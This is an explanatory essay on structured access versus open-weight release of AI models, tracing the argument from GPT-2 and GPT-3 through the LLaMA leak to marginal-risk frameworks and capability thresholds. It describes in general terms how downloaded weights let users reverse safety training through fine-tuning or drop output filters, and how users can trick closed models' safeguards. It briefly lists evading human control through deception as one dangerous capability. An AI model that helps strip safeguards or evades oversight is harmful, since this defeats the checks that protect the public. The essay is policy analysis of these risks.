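# How the case for structured access to AI models changed as open-weight models neared the frontier

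## Structured access, open weights and the models that narrowed the gap

Structured access means letting people use an AI model through a service its developer controls, without giving them a copy. The alternative is to publish the model so that anyone can download it. OpenAI provided an early example of structured access in 2020, when it opened its GPT-3 language models to approved users over the internet. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) named the practice and set out a theory of it. Advocates first argued that it keeps dangerous abilities away from people who would misuse them. Then, between 2023 and 2026, a series of downloadable models were only months behind the best models that developers kept under their own control, and advocates had to work out what structured access could still achieve.

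### Weights, services and downloads

A trained language model is mostly a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, a computer adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model predicts text well, and afterwards they hold what the model has learned. Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, reports that GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 753 billion parameters and takes up 1.51 terabytes, or about two bytes per parameter. The file would fit on an ordinary consumer hard disk.

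Anyone with the weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model. Z.ai's download page for a later model, *GLM-5.3*, gives one command that installs a program for running language models and a second that starts the model. The main obstacle is hardware. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, puts the minimum for that model at 217 gigabytes of memory, far more than a normal laptop has. But a company, a university department or a well-funded criminal group can buy or rent a large enough machine and run the model without asking Z.ai first.

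When a developer offers a model as a service, the weights stay on the developer's computers. Users send requests through a website or app, or from their own software through an application programming interface (API), and receive only the model's answers. Because every request goes through the developer's computers, the developer can log it, refuse it, filter the answer or close the account. When people run a downloaded model on their own machines, their requests never leave those machines. This benefits a hospital or law firm with confidential files, but it also means the developer can't see what anyone does with the model.

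Between total secrecy and total openness there are several steps. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment of the science that they wrote at the request of governments, set out seven:

- At the closed end are models that outsiders cannot use at all.
- Next come models that people reach only through a particular application, such as the image generator Midjourney.
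- Anthropic's Claude 4 is one step further along, because programmers can call it through an API.
- OpenAI's GPT-5 is on the fourth step: its customers can also adapt it to their needs through the service.
- From the fifth step on, the weights themselves are public, as with Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1.
- The last two steps add the training data and code, first with restrictions on use and then without.

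A closed model is one from the first four steps. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, even if its developer keeps other parts private.

People often call open-weight models "open source", but the term overstates what most developers release. Open source software comes with everything needed to rebuild and change it, which for a model would include the training data and code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. Licences also vary. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) notes that DeepSeek's models and GLM-5.2 carry the permissive MIT licence, which lets people use, change and sell them freely, while Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, requires a separate agreement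 from hosting businesses with revenue above $20 million. Courts have tested few of these terms. A licence gives a developer grounds to sue over a breach but does not technically prevent one, and Shevlane leaves licences out of the theory of structured access for separate treatment.

Many people also use open-weight models through a service, since renting is easier than buying the hardware. Customers can call Amazon's Ergo, for example, through Amazon's cloud platform, or they can download it and run it on their own hardware (Millward, 2026, *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*). Amazon can set any rules it likes for customers on its platform, but anyone who dislikes them can download the model instead. A controlled service therefore counts as structured access only when there is no other way to use the model.

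### Fine-tuning, and why nobody can take back a release

Fine-tuning trains a finished model a little further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which changes its weights and so its behaviour. It costs a small fraction of the original training. A hospital might fine-tune a model on medical notes, or a community on texts in a minority language that the developer neglected. Bengio and colleagues count fine-tuning among the main benefits of open weights, because training a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which most of the world cannot afford.

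Developers use the same technique to make models safer. They train a model on examples of refusing, say, to help with a weapon, and this changes its weights so that it tends to refuse such requests. Further training can therefore undo the effect. Bengio and colleagues describe three things a malicious user can do with downloaded weights: optimise the model for a harmful purpose, reverse its safety training, or delete the surrounding code that blocks harmful uses. The last is the simplest, because a filter that checks answers before the user sees them is a separate program, and someone running the model on their own computer can leave it out.

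A developer can also offer fine-tuning through a service, as OpenAI does with GPT-5. The customer sends the examples and the developer trains the model on its own machines, so the developer can inspect both the examples and the result, and it keeps the altered weights. Fine-tuning is therefore compatible with structured access, but a developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer refuse a particular change.

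Publishing weights is also irreversible. Websites such as Hugging Face, where developers post most open-weight models, can take a file down, which stops casual users but doesn't remove copies on private disks or other sites. Flaws are harder to correct for the same reason. The developer of a closed model can fix a flaw on its own servers and quickly give every user the new version. The developer of an open-weight model can post a repaired version, but people who prefer the old one will keep it, and businesses that have built products on it may never switch.

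### Two kinds of control

Shevlane treats a model as both a file, which people can inspect, copy and pass on, and a tool, which they can use. Publishing the weights gives people both. Structured access lets people use the tool while the developer keeps the file. Shevlane compares this to a keycard that lets its holder into certain rooms of a building without making them an owner. To provide this kind of access, a developer needs two kinds of control.

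Use controls govern who may use the model, for what, and how. Some are built into the software, like a model's training to refuse certain requests, and others are procedures. A developer that does not want its model used for medical diagnosis could remove medicine from the training data, but that is laborious and would make the model worse for everyone else. It would be simpler to vet customers and turn away those who want the model for diagnosis. OpenAI's rules for GPT-3 were mostly procedural. They classed some uses as generally safe, such as extracting keywords from a passage, and forbade others, such as spam. OpenAI judged a third group, including social media posts, case by case. It could enforce the rules because it could see the traffic and cut off people who broke them.

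Modification and reproduction controls stop users from changing the model or building their own version of it. The basic controls are keeping the weights and training code private and guarding the servers against theft. A subtler one is capping the number of requests each customer can make. Without a cap, a customer could train a new model on many of the original's answers, a technique now called distillation, and get something like a copy without access to the weights.

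A van rental firm uses both kinds of control. It controls use by checking a customer's driving licence before handing over the keys, and it controls modification by sealing the speed limiter so that the customer cannot remove it. Controls on modification protect controls on use, since a speed limit means little if any customer with a spanner can remove the limiter. For the same reason, Shevlane treats a cloud service as the natural way to provide structured access. Developers could in principle distribute a model with the controls built in, by encrypting the weights or making them stop working when altered, but Shevlane calls this "an uphill struggle".

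OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 does not fit this definition. OpenAI trained the language model in several sizes and at first shared only the smaller versions, which it expected to write less convincing fake news. This was a staged release, in which a developer publishes in steps so that it can watch the effects of one step before taking the next. Shevlane classes it as selective disclosure. People who downloaded the smaller versions could do as they liked with them, and holding back a larger model is a crude way to prevent misuse, since a smaller one is worse at harmless tasks as well. GPT-3, a year later, does fit the definition. Writers often treat the two releases as the beginning of one policy, and in a sense they were, since OpenAI was acting on the same worry about disinformation. But GPT-3 was the only one of the two that OpenAI kept any control over once people were using it.

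### From GPT-2 to Amazon Ergo

The table lists the two OpenAI precedents and then the open-weight models that matter most for the argument. The dates for the open-weight models from LLaMA to GLM-5.3 come from Lambert, and those for the last two come from Raschka (2026), *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. Open-weight models are dated by the release of their weights, which sometimes came after the announcement. In model names, a number followed by "B", as in Mistral 7B, gives the number of parameters in billions; most other numbers indicate the version.

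| Date | Model | Developer | What people could get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | GPT-2 | OpenAI (US) | Weights, smaller versions first |
| June 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI (US) | Service for approved users |
| February 2023 | LLaMA | Meta (US) | Weights |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Meta (US) | Weights |
| September 2023 | Mistral 7B | Mistral (France) | Weights |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Meta (US) | Weights |
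| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | Weights |
| April 2025 | Qwen3 | Alibaba (China) | Weights |
| July 2025 | Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI (China) | Weights |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss | OpenAI (US) | Weights |
| 16 June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai (China) | Weights, three days after the service |
| 27 July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI (China) | Weights, eleven days after the announcement |
| 28 August 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Z.ai (China) | Weights, two weeks after the announcement |
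| 4 November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI (China) | Weights, twelve days after the service |
| 1 December 2026 | Ergo | Amazon (US) | Weights and service together |

DeepSeek-R1 made the narrowing gap hard to overlook. On a number of standard tests it performed about as well as o1, then a leading closed model from OpenAI. Seven months later OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. Open-weight models also grew. Mistral 7B has seven billion parameters, while Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* puts Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion. When Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared, Willison (2026) observed in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that no open-weight model had scored so high relative to the frontier, meaning the most capable models of the day. By Raschka's measure, a closed model had first reached the same level only 64 days before Moonshot published the weights.

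The last column shows that some developers offer a model as a service before releasing its weights, which blurs the line between closed and open. Moonshot put Kimi K3.1 Pro online as a service on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that it kept the promise. For those twelve days the model was closed, and Moonshot could have monitored its users, changed the model or withdrawn it. Once the weights were out, any rule Moonshot enforced through its service bound only the customers who chose to stay. Z.ai's two-week delay with GLM-5.3 is more interesting because the company held the weights back out of concern about what the model could do.

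Four of the last five models in the table come from two Chinese companies, two from each. Structured access at every American laboratory would not have kept those four models off the internet, and most of the argument since 2025 has been about the implications.

### Who the advocates are

No organisation speaks for structured access, but the idea took shape among researchers around the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group that began at Oxford. In the chapter, Shevlane thanks several people who have led the centre or worked there, including Allan Dafoe, Ben Garfinkel and Markus Anderljung. This doesn't mean they endorsed the chapter, but it does show that it was discussed among people connected to the centre.

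Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic are a second group, and they have a conflict of interest because their employers make money by selling access to closed models. Shevlane acknowledged that commercial motives and worry about misuse both favored keeping GPT-3 closed. This conflict doesn't make the argument wrong, but it does make a company's decision to keep its weights private weak evidence of what its staff believe about safety. OpenAI is also hard to place on one side, since it released gpt-oss with open weights.

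Government bodies came later. The most important here is the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities and provides the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report*. The report makes no policy recommendations, and the companies that reviewed it include Meta and Hugging Face as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, so it is a factual source rather than advocacy for either side. Policy scholars such as Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, have written about what society should do with the time before an ability becomes widely available.

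These people did not all start from the same position, and few have published a retraction. The case for structured access sometimes looks different in 2026 than it did in 2022 because one person has changed emphasis. Shevlane, for instance, had already listed the power to withdraw a capability after release among the advantages of a cloud service, so a later author who puts that power first is giving an old point more prominence. At other times, the case comes from someone new who never held the earlier view.

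## The original case: controlled access keeps dangerous capabilities from misusers

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 and, in the same post, declined to publish most of it. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and could write a page or more of coherent prose, though it often needed a few attempts and could do badly on technical subjects. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuses that worried the company: misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive posts on social media, and spam or phishing. These are all cheap ways to deceive or harass people, and the list does not mention weapons.

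At first OpenAI released only a version with 117 million parameters and withheld the larger ones, the training data and the training code. It released a version with 345 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. From May it also shared the two largest versions privately with partners in AI research and security who were working on how society could prepare.

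OpenAI acknowledged in February that other researchers could reproduce the model, and said only that withholding it would limit how many did so at first and give the field more time for discussion. In May it said the purpose of releasing the model in stages was to give people time to study each version, discuss its implications and see what happened before the next one. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's report on the release, likewise present the gaps between versions as time to analyse risks and benefits. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, describe the policy as an attempt "to buy time" for testing, for preparing against misuse and for society to adapt.

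When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it reported its own and its partners' findings. Terrorism and extremism researchers at the Middlebury Institute had fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist positions and produced synthetic propaganda for each. In a Cornell study, people rated the credibility of the full model's text 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next-largest version, so releasing the full model seemed to add little danger. OpenAI's detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's output, which the company thought was too low to rely on alone. OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had found no strong evidence that anyone had done so.

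That last finding is hard to interpret. The delay may have worked, or the danger may have been small from the start. OpenAI could also have missed misuse, since it could not see what people did with the versions they had downloaded. Meanwhile, two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version of GPT-2 to show that holding it back was futile, and by November other groups had released larger models. OpenAI finished its plan anyway, partly to give future developers a complete example.

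### GPT-3 as a service

OpenAI stopped releasing weights with GPT-3, which it offered only through an API. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons. Selling access would help pay for the company's research. Few organisations other than large companies could have afforded to run the models themselves. And OpenAI could respond to misuse by adjusting access to the API, which it could not do for a model it had already published.

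Only the last of these reasons is about safety, and the commercial reason was substantial. In September 2020, OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products (OpenAI, 2020). The deal would have been worth far less if Microsoft could have downloaded the model for free. But the safety reason also affected how the service worked. OpenAI reviewed every application before it went live, asking who the end users were and how the builder would deal with misuse. It was most wary of applications that let users generate large amounts of text on any subject, and it favoured ones with a narrow topic, limits on length or a person checking the output.

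Controlled access also limited research. Tens of thousands applied to OpenAI's academic access programme, and the company began with what it called a very limited number. It gave priority to work on fairness and representation, so it was choosing both which outsiders got access and what they could study.

### Why publishing might help attackers more

The argument so far assumes that publishing a model helps people who would misuse it more than people who would defend against misuse. In computer security, disclosure often helps defenders more. Someone who finds a flaw in a program tells the maker and later the public, the maker writes a fix within weeks, and users receive it automatically. Several critics of the GPT-2 decision used this reasoning to call for prompt publication.

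Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argued that the comparison often fails for AI. They cite a fraud in which criminals used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive's voice over the telephone. The fraud exploited people's trust in a voice they recognise, which no software update can fix. Detection may not work either, because an attacker can train a model to evade a detector, and checking every call for fake voices might require mass surveillance. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases. They did not weigh the other benefits of open science, such as economic growth.

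They also concluded that publishing a discovery most helps moderately skilled attackers, who can apply it but could not have made it themselves. Highly skilled attackers could make the discovery alone, and unskilled ones cannot use it. Model weights are especially useful to people who cannot afford to train a model. The original case was therefore mainly about fraudsters, propagandists and small groups, and much less about governments with their own laboratories.

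A common objection was already that holding back achieves little if another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe asked researchers to leave this out of their decisions and follow the rule they would want for the whole field. That is a reasonable way to choose a norm, but developers may not follow it, and one developer's restraint protects nobody if another publishes.

### Shevlane's argument for hosting

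Shevlane's 2022 chapter explains why choosing what to publish is a poor way to control a model. A hospital can release some facts about its patients and withhold others, but weights can't be divided like this, because the same file can produce both essays and phishing emails. Shevlane finds no "sweet spot" where people know enough to run the model but not enough to do whatever they like with it. The developers of Microsoft's chatbot DialoGPT, for example, were worried about offensive replies, so they published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. This stopped users who couldn't find substitute code online, but anyone who found it could use the full model and get the offensive replies too.

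Developers also cannot take back information they have shared, which is serious because a technology's effects are hard to predict and can change as other technologies appear. *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane's shorter account for the Centre for the Governance of AI, connects this problem with the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that by the time a technology's effects are clear, they are already irreversible. Another difficulty is that recipients can pass information on, so sharing a model only with trustworthy people gives limited protection.

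Hosting a model avoids both difficulties because users never receive the file. The developer can monitor use, cap requests, give a vetted laboratory more access than a stranger, change the rules, and withdraw an ability that turns out to be harmful. It can also approve very specific uses. Shevlane describes a chatbot built on GPT-3 that answers only mathematics questions. The builder's software inserts each question into a template with a few worked examples, including one in which the chatbot declines a question about politics. GPT-3 then continues the pattern. OpenAI can see the template, so in principle it would notice if the builder later turned the product into a general chatbot.

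OpenAI (2024) later gave an example of such monitoring in comments to a US government agency, reporting that it and Microsoft had detected and disrupted state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. With the weights, those hackers could have run the models on their own hardware, where OpenAI couldn't monitor them. But monitoring has limits. In a forum discussion of *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, one reader pointed out that thorough checking would take a lot of labour and that misusers would hide their purpose. Someone replied that they expected software to do much of the work, but conceded that a user's requests and the model's answers won't always reveal what the user is up to.

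Shevlane does not count GPT-2 as structured access, because OpenAI gave out a model file at every stage of the release. The Middlebury researchers who fine-tuned GPT-2 to produce propaganda were working with OpenAI, but an extremist group could have fine-tuned the published versions the same way without asking, and OpenAI would probably never have known.

### Who gets the power

Hosting gives developers a great deal of power over everyone else, and a company that sells access has an interest in how it uses that power. Shevlane accepts this concern but replies, first, that the company need not make the decisions itself. Governments could set the rules, as they do when they ban shops from selling alcohol to children, or an independent body could host many developers' models and decide who may use them. Bommasani and colleagues had similarly suggested that a neutral board choose who gets early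 access in staged releases. They hoped this would reassure auditors who feared losing access if they published unflattering results.

The other reply is that publishing a model may not distribute power at all. It draws on Wesley Hohfeld, an American legal theorist of the early twentieth century who separated several things that people loosely call rights. Someone who downloads a model gains the freedom to use it as they like, but they don't gain a power, which in Hohfeld's terms is the ability to change what other people may do. If a company publishes a face-recognition model, a million people can run it, but none of them has any say over how the others use it. Shevlane argues that people could have such a say only through shared rules, which publishing the model makes harder to enforce.

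He also doubts that the weak would benefit most. Making handcuffs widely available does not spread the power of arrest, because the law reserves that power for the police. An employee likewise cannot turn the company's surveillance software on the boss.

The distinction between a freedom and a power is sound, but Hohfeld's category of immunity also matters here. An immunity is a position that someone else has no power to change. People who hold a model's weights have something like an immunity, since the developer can't charge them more, alter the model they rely on or cut them off. GPT-3's customers had no such protection. Later arguments about concentrated power often depend on how much this protection is worth. Shevlane's first reply also depended on institutions that nobody had yet built, and he notes in his post that OpenAI decided for itself which uses of GPT-3 to permit.

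### Four assumptions, and the models that tested them

In its strongest form, the case for controlled access was that it would keep dangerous abilities out of general circulation. For one company's service to do this, the company had to be well ahead of its rivals, few others could have the means to reproduce its model, those few had to restrict their versions too, and nobody could leak the weights. Advocates recognized that some of these conditions might not hold. OpenAI had admitted that others could copy GPT-2, and Shevlane and Dafoe had asked for restraint across the field because they knew that one group's restraint was not enough.

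By the end of 2021, less than two years after GPT-3 appeared, other developers had trained language models that were as large or larger, though outsiders could use them only through paid services, if at all. In May 2022, *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) presented a model with 175 billion parameters that Meta had trained to replicate GPT-3. Without worked examples in the prompt, it roughly matched GPT-3 on ten standard tasks and did worse on three, while both models behaved erratically on three more. But OpenAI had already moved beyond the 2020 version of GPT-3 that Meta had matched. Meta's model followed direct instructions poorly, and Zhang and colleagues suggested that it might need the methods used for InstructGPT, a newer OpenAI model.

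Reproducing such a model was still far beyond a fraudster. Meta trained OPT on 992 specialised processors, and hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts in two months. But misusers only needed one capable group to publish a model, and that group did not have to be a technology giant. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, came from BigScience, an open collaboration in which more than 1,200 people registered and hundreds contributed. A French public grant provided the computing. BLOOM's model card, reproduced in *Stronger Together* (2023), is dated 6 July 2022, two months after OPT.

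The assumption that capable groups would restrict their models was the weakest of the four. Meta restricted OPT only in part, publishing the versions with up to 66 billion parameters and offering the largest to researchers on request, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. Zhang and colleagues thought the technology was not ready for commercial products, and they found that OPT produced toxic text more often than GPT-3. They also argued that the whole research community should define the risks, and that it could do so only if it had the models to study. OpenAI had taken nearly the opposite approach, judging the risks itself and then deciding who could have access.

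BigScience went further and gave everyone the weights, under a licence that restricts some uses. In *BLOOM* (2022), the collaboration complained that closed models had excluded most researchers and that most large models learned mainly from English text. It also saw serious social dangers in letting corporations develop the technology alone. BigScience had considered the question of harm, drafting an ethical charter and studying the relevant law before it trained anything. Shevlane and Dafoe had asked researchers to choose the rule they would want everyone to follow, and BigScience had in effect chosen openness.

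Companies could benefit from publishing model weights whether or not they believed release was safe. In its 2024 comments, OpenAI listed brand, recruitment and the hope of attracting outside developers among companies' reasons to publish. Mistral published the weights of its first model in September 2023. According to the survey *Large Language Models* (2024), this seven-billion-parameter model outperformed the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 on every benchmark tested. OpenAI had hosted GPT-3 partly because hardly anyone could afford to run it, and good small models weakened that reason.

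### The LLaMA leak

The fourth assumption, that weights stay with the people who are supposed to have them, proved false in early 2023. On 24 February, Meta AI's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) offered researchers a family of models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Meta gave out the weights case by case, CyberScoop reported, but a week later someone posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The files spread quickly over file-sharing networks, and someone asked Meta on its code page to add the link. Meta said it would keep sharing its research, according to Fortune (2023).

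Anyone could now download a model that did better than GPT-3, for which OpenAI had been vetting customers since 2020. In Meta's tests, reported in *LLaMA* (2023), the 13-billion-parameter version outperformed GPT-3 at less than a tenth of its size. The leak also put conscientious users at a disadvantage, as the newsletter article *Runaway LLaMA* pointed out. A Stanford team that had fine-tuned LLaMA to follow instructions withheld the resulting weights while it discussed the matter with Meta, but people with worse intentions had no reason to wait.

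The LLaMA leak is weaker evidence against structured access than it looks, because Meta had sent the files to outsiders, the kind of selective sharing that Shevlane had warned about a year earlier. The leak of Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image generator, is stronger evidence. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) recounts that Stability AI first offered the model as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after twelve days. Hosting works only if the developer also keeps every copy of the weights from getting out. Even then, a spammer who has another developer's leaked model, such as LLaMA, has little reason to apply to OpenAI for access.

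### What the early case already contained

Several arguments that became prominent after 2023 were part of the case from the start. OpenAI argued in its first GPT-2 announcement that delay gives people time to prepare. When it released the second version of the model in May 2019, one reason it gave was that many others could already train something similar, an argument later writers call marginal risk. It also gave the largest versions to security researchers before releasing them to the public, a small forerunner of today's trusted access programmes. In 2020, two years before Shevlane's chapter, OpenAI listed the ability to withdraw a model among its reasons for hosting GPT-3.

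The 2022 case for controlled access was in one respect more ambitious than the 2019 case. OpenAI expected others to catch up with GPT-2 in 2019 and wanted to slow them down. Shevlane, writing in 2022, described the aim of structured access as preventing dangerous capabilities from becoming widely accessible, although he also hoped researchers would understand a model before its spread became irreversible. Advocates who argue for delay today have given up some of Shevlane's ambition and returned to something close to OpenAI's original position.

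Nobody had distinguished ordinary harms from catastrophic ones, so the early case for controlled access applied to any model that could write convincing spam. Shevlane compared AI services to laboratories that screen orders for synthetic DNA in case a customer wants to make a biological weapon, but did not suggest that a language model could help make one. The early case also included little about which defences people should build in the time that controlled access gained them. The most concrete defence OpenAI offered was a detector for GPT-2's text, which it released along with the full model while admitting that the release would help people evade the detector.

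## The narrower case: restrict only models with catastrophic capabilities

In the months after LLaMA leaked in early 2023, advocates of structured access began to argue for narrower restrictions. They now said that developers could publish most models and should withhold weights only above a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a release could contribute to a catastrophe. The new argument came from much the same group as the old one. Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI worked on both papers that set it out, and Shevlane commented on both.

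### What the advocates conceded

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, agreed that publishing models "can be an important public good", because it makes advanced AI cheaper and lets academics study large models and hold developers to account. They wanted tighter rules only for what they called frontier models, meaning general-purpose models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. (Most writers use "frontier" for the best models of the day, dangerous or not.) Their examples of such abilities were helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, producing highly persuasive disinformation tailored to individuals, carrying out unprecedented cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. They admitted it was unclear where to draw the line, but suggested as a rough start that regulators look at models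 trained with a very large amount of computation, and cited an estimate of 10²⁶ operations.

Critics of the GPT-2 decision had pointed to computer security, where researchers publish the flaws they find. Anderljung and colleagues used the same analogy but pointed to an earlier step, when researchers keep a flaw secret while the company writes a fix. Developers could likewise hold back a model with potentially dangerous abilities until they could show that it was safe to deploy.

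A developer would first assess a model's risk and then decide how to release it. The table gives the paper's four proposed levels and its example for each.

| Assessed risk | Example | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers elementary-school biology questions and some high-school ones | Nothing beyond what other AI rules require |
| None found, but notable uncertainty | An assistant that reads and synthesises scientific literature as well as a person but has no new insights | Keeps the weights from high-risk parties and monitors, for perhaps 12 months |
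| Some severe risks, some safe uses | An assistant that helps create vaccines but could also predict which pathogens would escape them | Vets customers, restricts fine-tuning and monitors use |
| Severe risks that safeguards cannot reliably reduce | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture | Does not deploy the model, guards it against theft and considers deleting it |

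This is stricter than the phrase "public good" suggests. In the second row, the developer still controls who gets the weights even though nobody has found a severe risk. It would lose that control by posting the weights for download. Many models that people download in 2026 are probably at least as capable as the assistant in that row.

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) conceded that openness had so far brought substantial net benefits for most software and AI, and they stated that they were not calling any existing model too risky to publish. They were concerned with extreme risks, which they defined as significant physical harm or disruption to key functions of society. To indicate the scale, they cited work by Shevlane that mentions tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They argued that a developer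 should not publish a model's weights, "at least initially", if it found that the model posed such risks and that these outweighed the benefits of openness. It might publish them later, once society had better defences.

Seger and colleagues defined their target by a fixed level of capability, not by whichever model is best, so they avoided the word "frontier". A model that can help someone make a weapon remains dangerous after a better model overtakes it, and they wanted developers to stay cautious with models that had fallen behind the leaders. This matters for open-weight models, which usually trail the best closed ones. A rule that covered only the leading models would let developers release a dangerous model as soon as a stronger one appeared.

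Seger and colleagues devoted much of their paper to whether developers could provide the benefits of openness in other ways. Safety researchers could get deeper access through a special API, and trusted collaborators could download the weights after the developer had checked who they were. They acknowledged that a company with too many requests to handle might favour researchers it knows, or ones who suit its commercial interests, so they suggested that an independent body decide who gets access. They also warned that companies might use safety as an excuse to gain an advantage over competitors.

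Conceding that existing models could be open shifted the burden of proof, though the concession was easy to make because people had already downloaded many of them. OpenAI had offered GPT-3 only as a service partly because it could not predict the misuse. The narrower case kept the same reasons why release is risky, but it requires anyone who wants to keep a model closed on safety grounds to show that the model has, or may well have, an ability that could cause a catastrophe.

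### Marginal risk: dangerous compared with what?

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, including researchers from Princeton, Stanford, Meta and Hugging Face, proposed judging open-weight models by their marginal risk, the risk they add beyond closed models and older technologies such as web search. They argued that the debate had neglected this comparison. An ability that sounds alarming may add little to what people can already do. An open-weight model that recites facts about a virus from Wikipedia, for example, adds nothing.

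Their framework has six steps, and they worked through it for attackers who use a model to find flaws in software:

1. **Identify the threat.** The attackers could be lone hackers, small groups or teams with a government behind them, and each has different resources.
2. **Describe the risk without open-weight models.** Attackers have long used automated tools, including fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until something breaks. They need only one flaw that works, while defenders have to worry about all of them.
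3. **Describe the existing defences.** Companies layer their protections so that one flaw does not expose everything, run the same tools on their own code, and pay outsiders who report flaws.
4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had succeeded in automating the search with an open-weight model. They also doubted that closed models were much safer here, because a criminal and a security engineer would ask the same question. When they gave ChatGPT and Meta's Llama 2 a piece of code with a known flaw, both found it.
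5. **Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk.** Defenders can use language models too, and other researchers had already used them to make a popular fuzzer test more code. Defenders also have better access to their own systems.
6. **State the assumptions.** The analysis assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

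They concluded that the marginal risk from the models of early 2024 was low, but a much stronger model could invalidate the assumptions in the last step.

Kapoor and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion when they applied the framework to sexual images made without the subject's consent. Open-weight image generators had let people with no special skill make such images of particular individuals, which had taken more skill and effort with Photoshop. Developers of closed generators could enforce rules against this, but users of open-weight ones could easily get round them. The researchers found considerable marginal risk, real victims and no easy defence. This is awkward for the narrower case, because the clearest evidence of harm from open weights concerned models well short of a catastrophic threshold. Someone who wants to restrict only catastrophic capabilities has to leave that harm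 to other measures, such as action against the sites that distribute the images.

Kapoor and colleagues also applied the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete, all except a study of computer-generated child sexual abuse material. One of the six was by Seger and colleagues, who discussed cyberattacks but described malware only in broad terms, named no clear attackers, and made no comparison with information on the internet or with closed models whose safeguards users can trick. Gopal and colleagues, in a 2023 paper on pandemic pathogens, similarly did not examine how much of the same information was already on the web. Two other studies had found that language models did not significantly improve access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet alone.

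Kapoor and colleagues wrote that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong, but cannot by itself show that open weights increase the risk. They also acknowledged that their framework leaves out dangers nobody has thought of and offers no way to weigh risks against benefits. The advocates had used the idea of marginal risk too. Seven months earlier, Anderljung and colleagues had written that regulators should count a capability as dangerous only if access to it significantly increased the risk of harm compared with what people could do without the model. The two groups disagreed mainly about what to do while the evidence was missing.

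### Small steps and a moving baseline

One objection to the marginal-risk test is that many small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Suppose twenty developers in turn publish a model that raises the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack by 0.05 percentage points. Each release makes little difference, but together they raise the chance by a full percentage point. If each developer compares its model with those already available, the baseline rises with every release, and no single release looks dangerous.

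Kapoor and colleagues avoid part of this problem because two of their steps concern a world without any open-weight models. But they also allow comparison with closed models, which keep improving. An open-weight model that could help with a serious cyberattack might still seem to add little if a determined user could get the same help by tricking a closed model. The test that Anderljung and colleagues proposed is more exposed to the problem, because what people can do without a given model includes what they can do with a rival developer's model.

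The January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report described broad agreement that people should judge openness by marginal risk. That agreement does not settle how much added risk is too much, and the 2026 edition, which makes no policy recommendations, does not set a limit either. Waiting for better evidence is also risky. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from a Brussels research group, warns that without advance testing, people may learn that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold only after someone has misused it.

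### A red line for virology

A fixed limit on absolute ability would not drift in this way. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed one in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They wanted governments to agree on a "definitive prohibition" against releasing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. Their conclusion extends the restriction to models with advanced cyberattack abilities.

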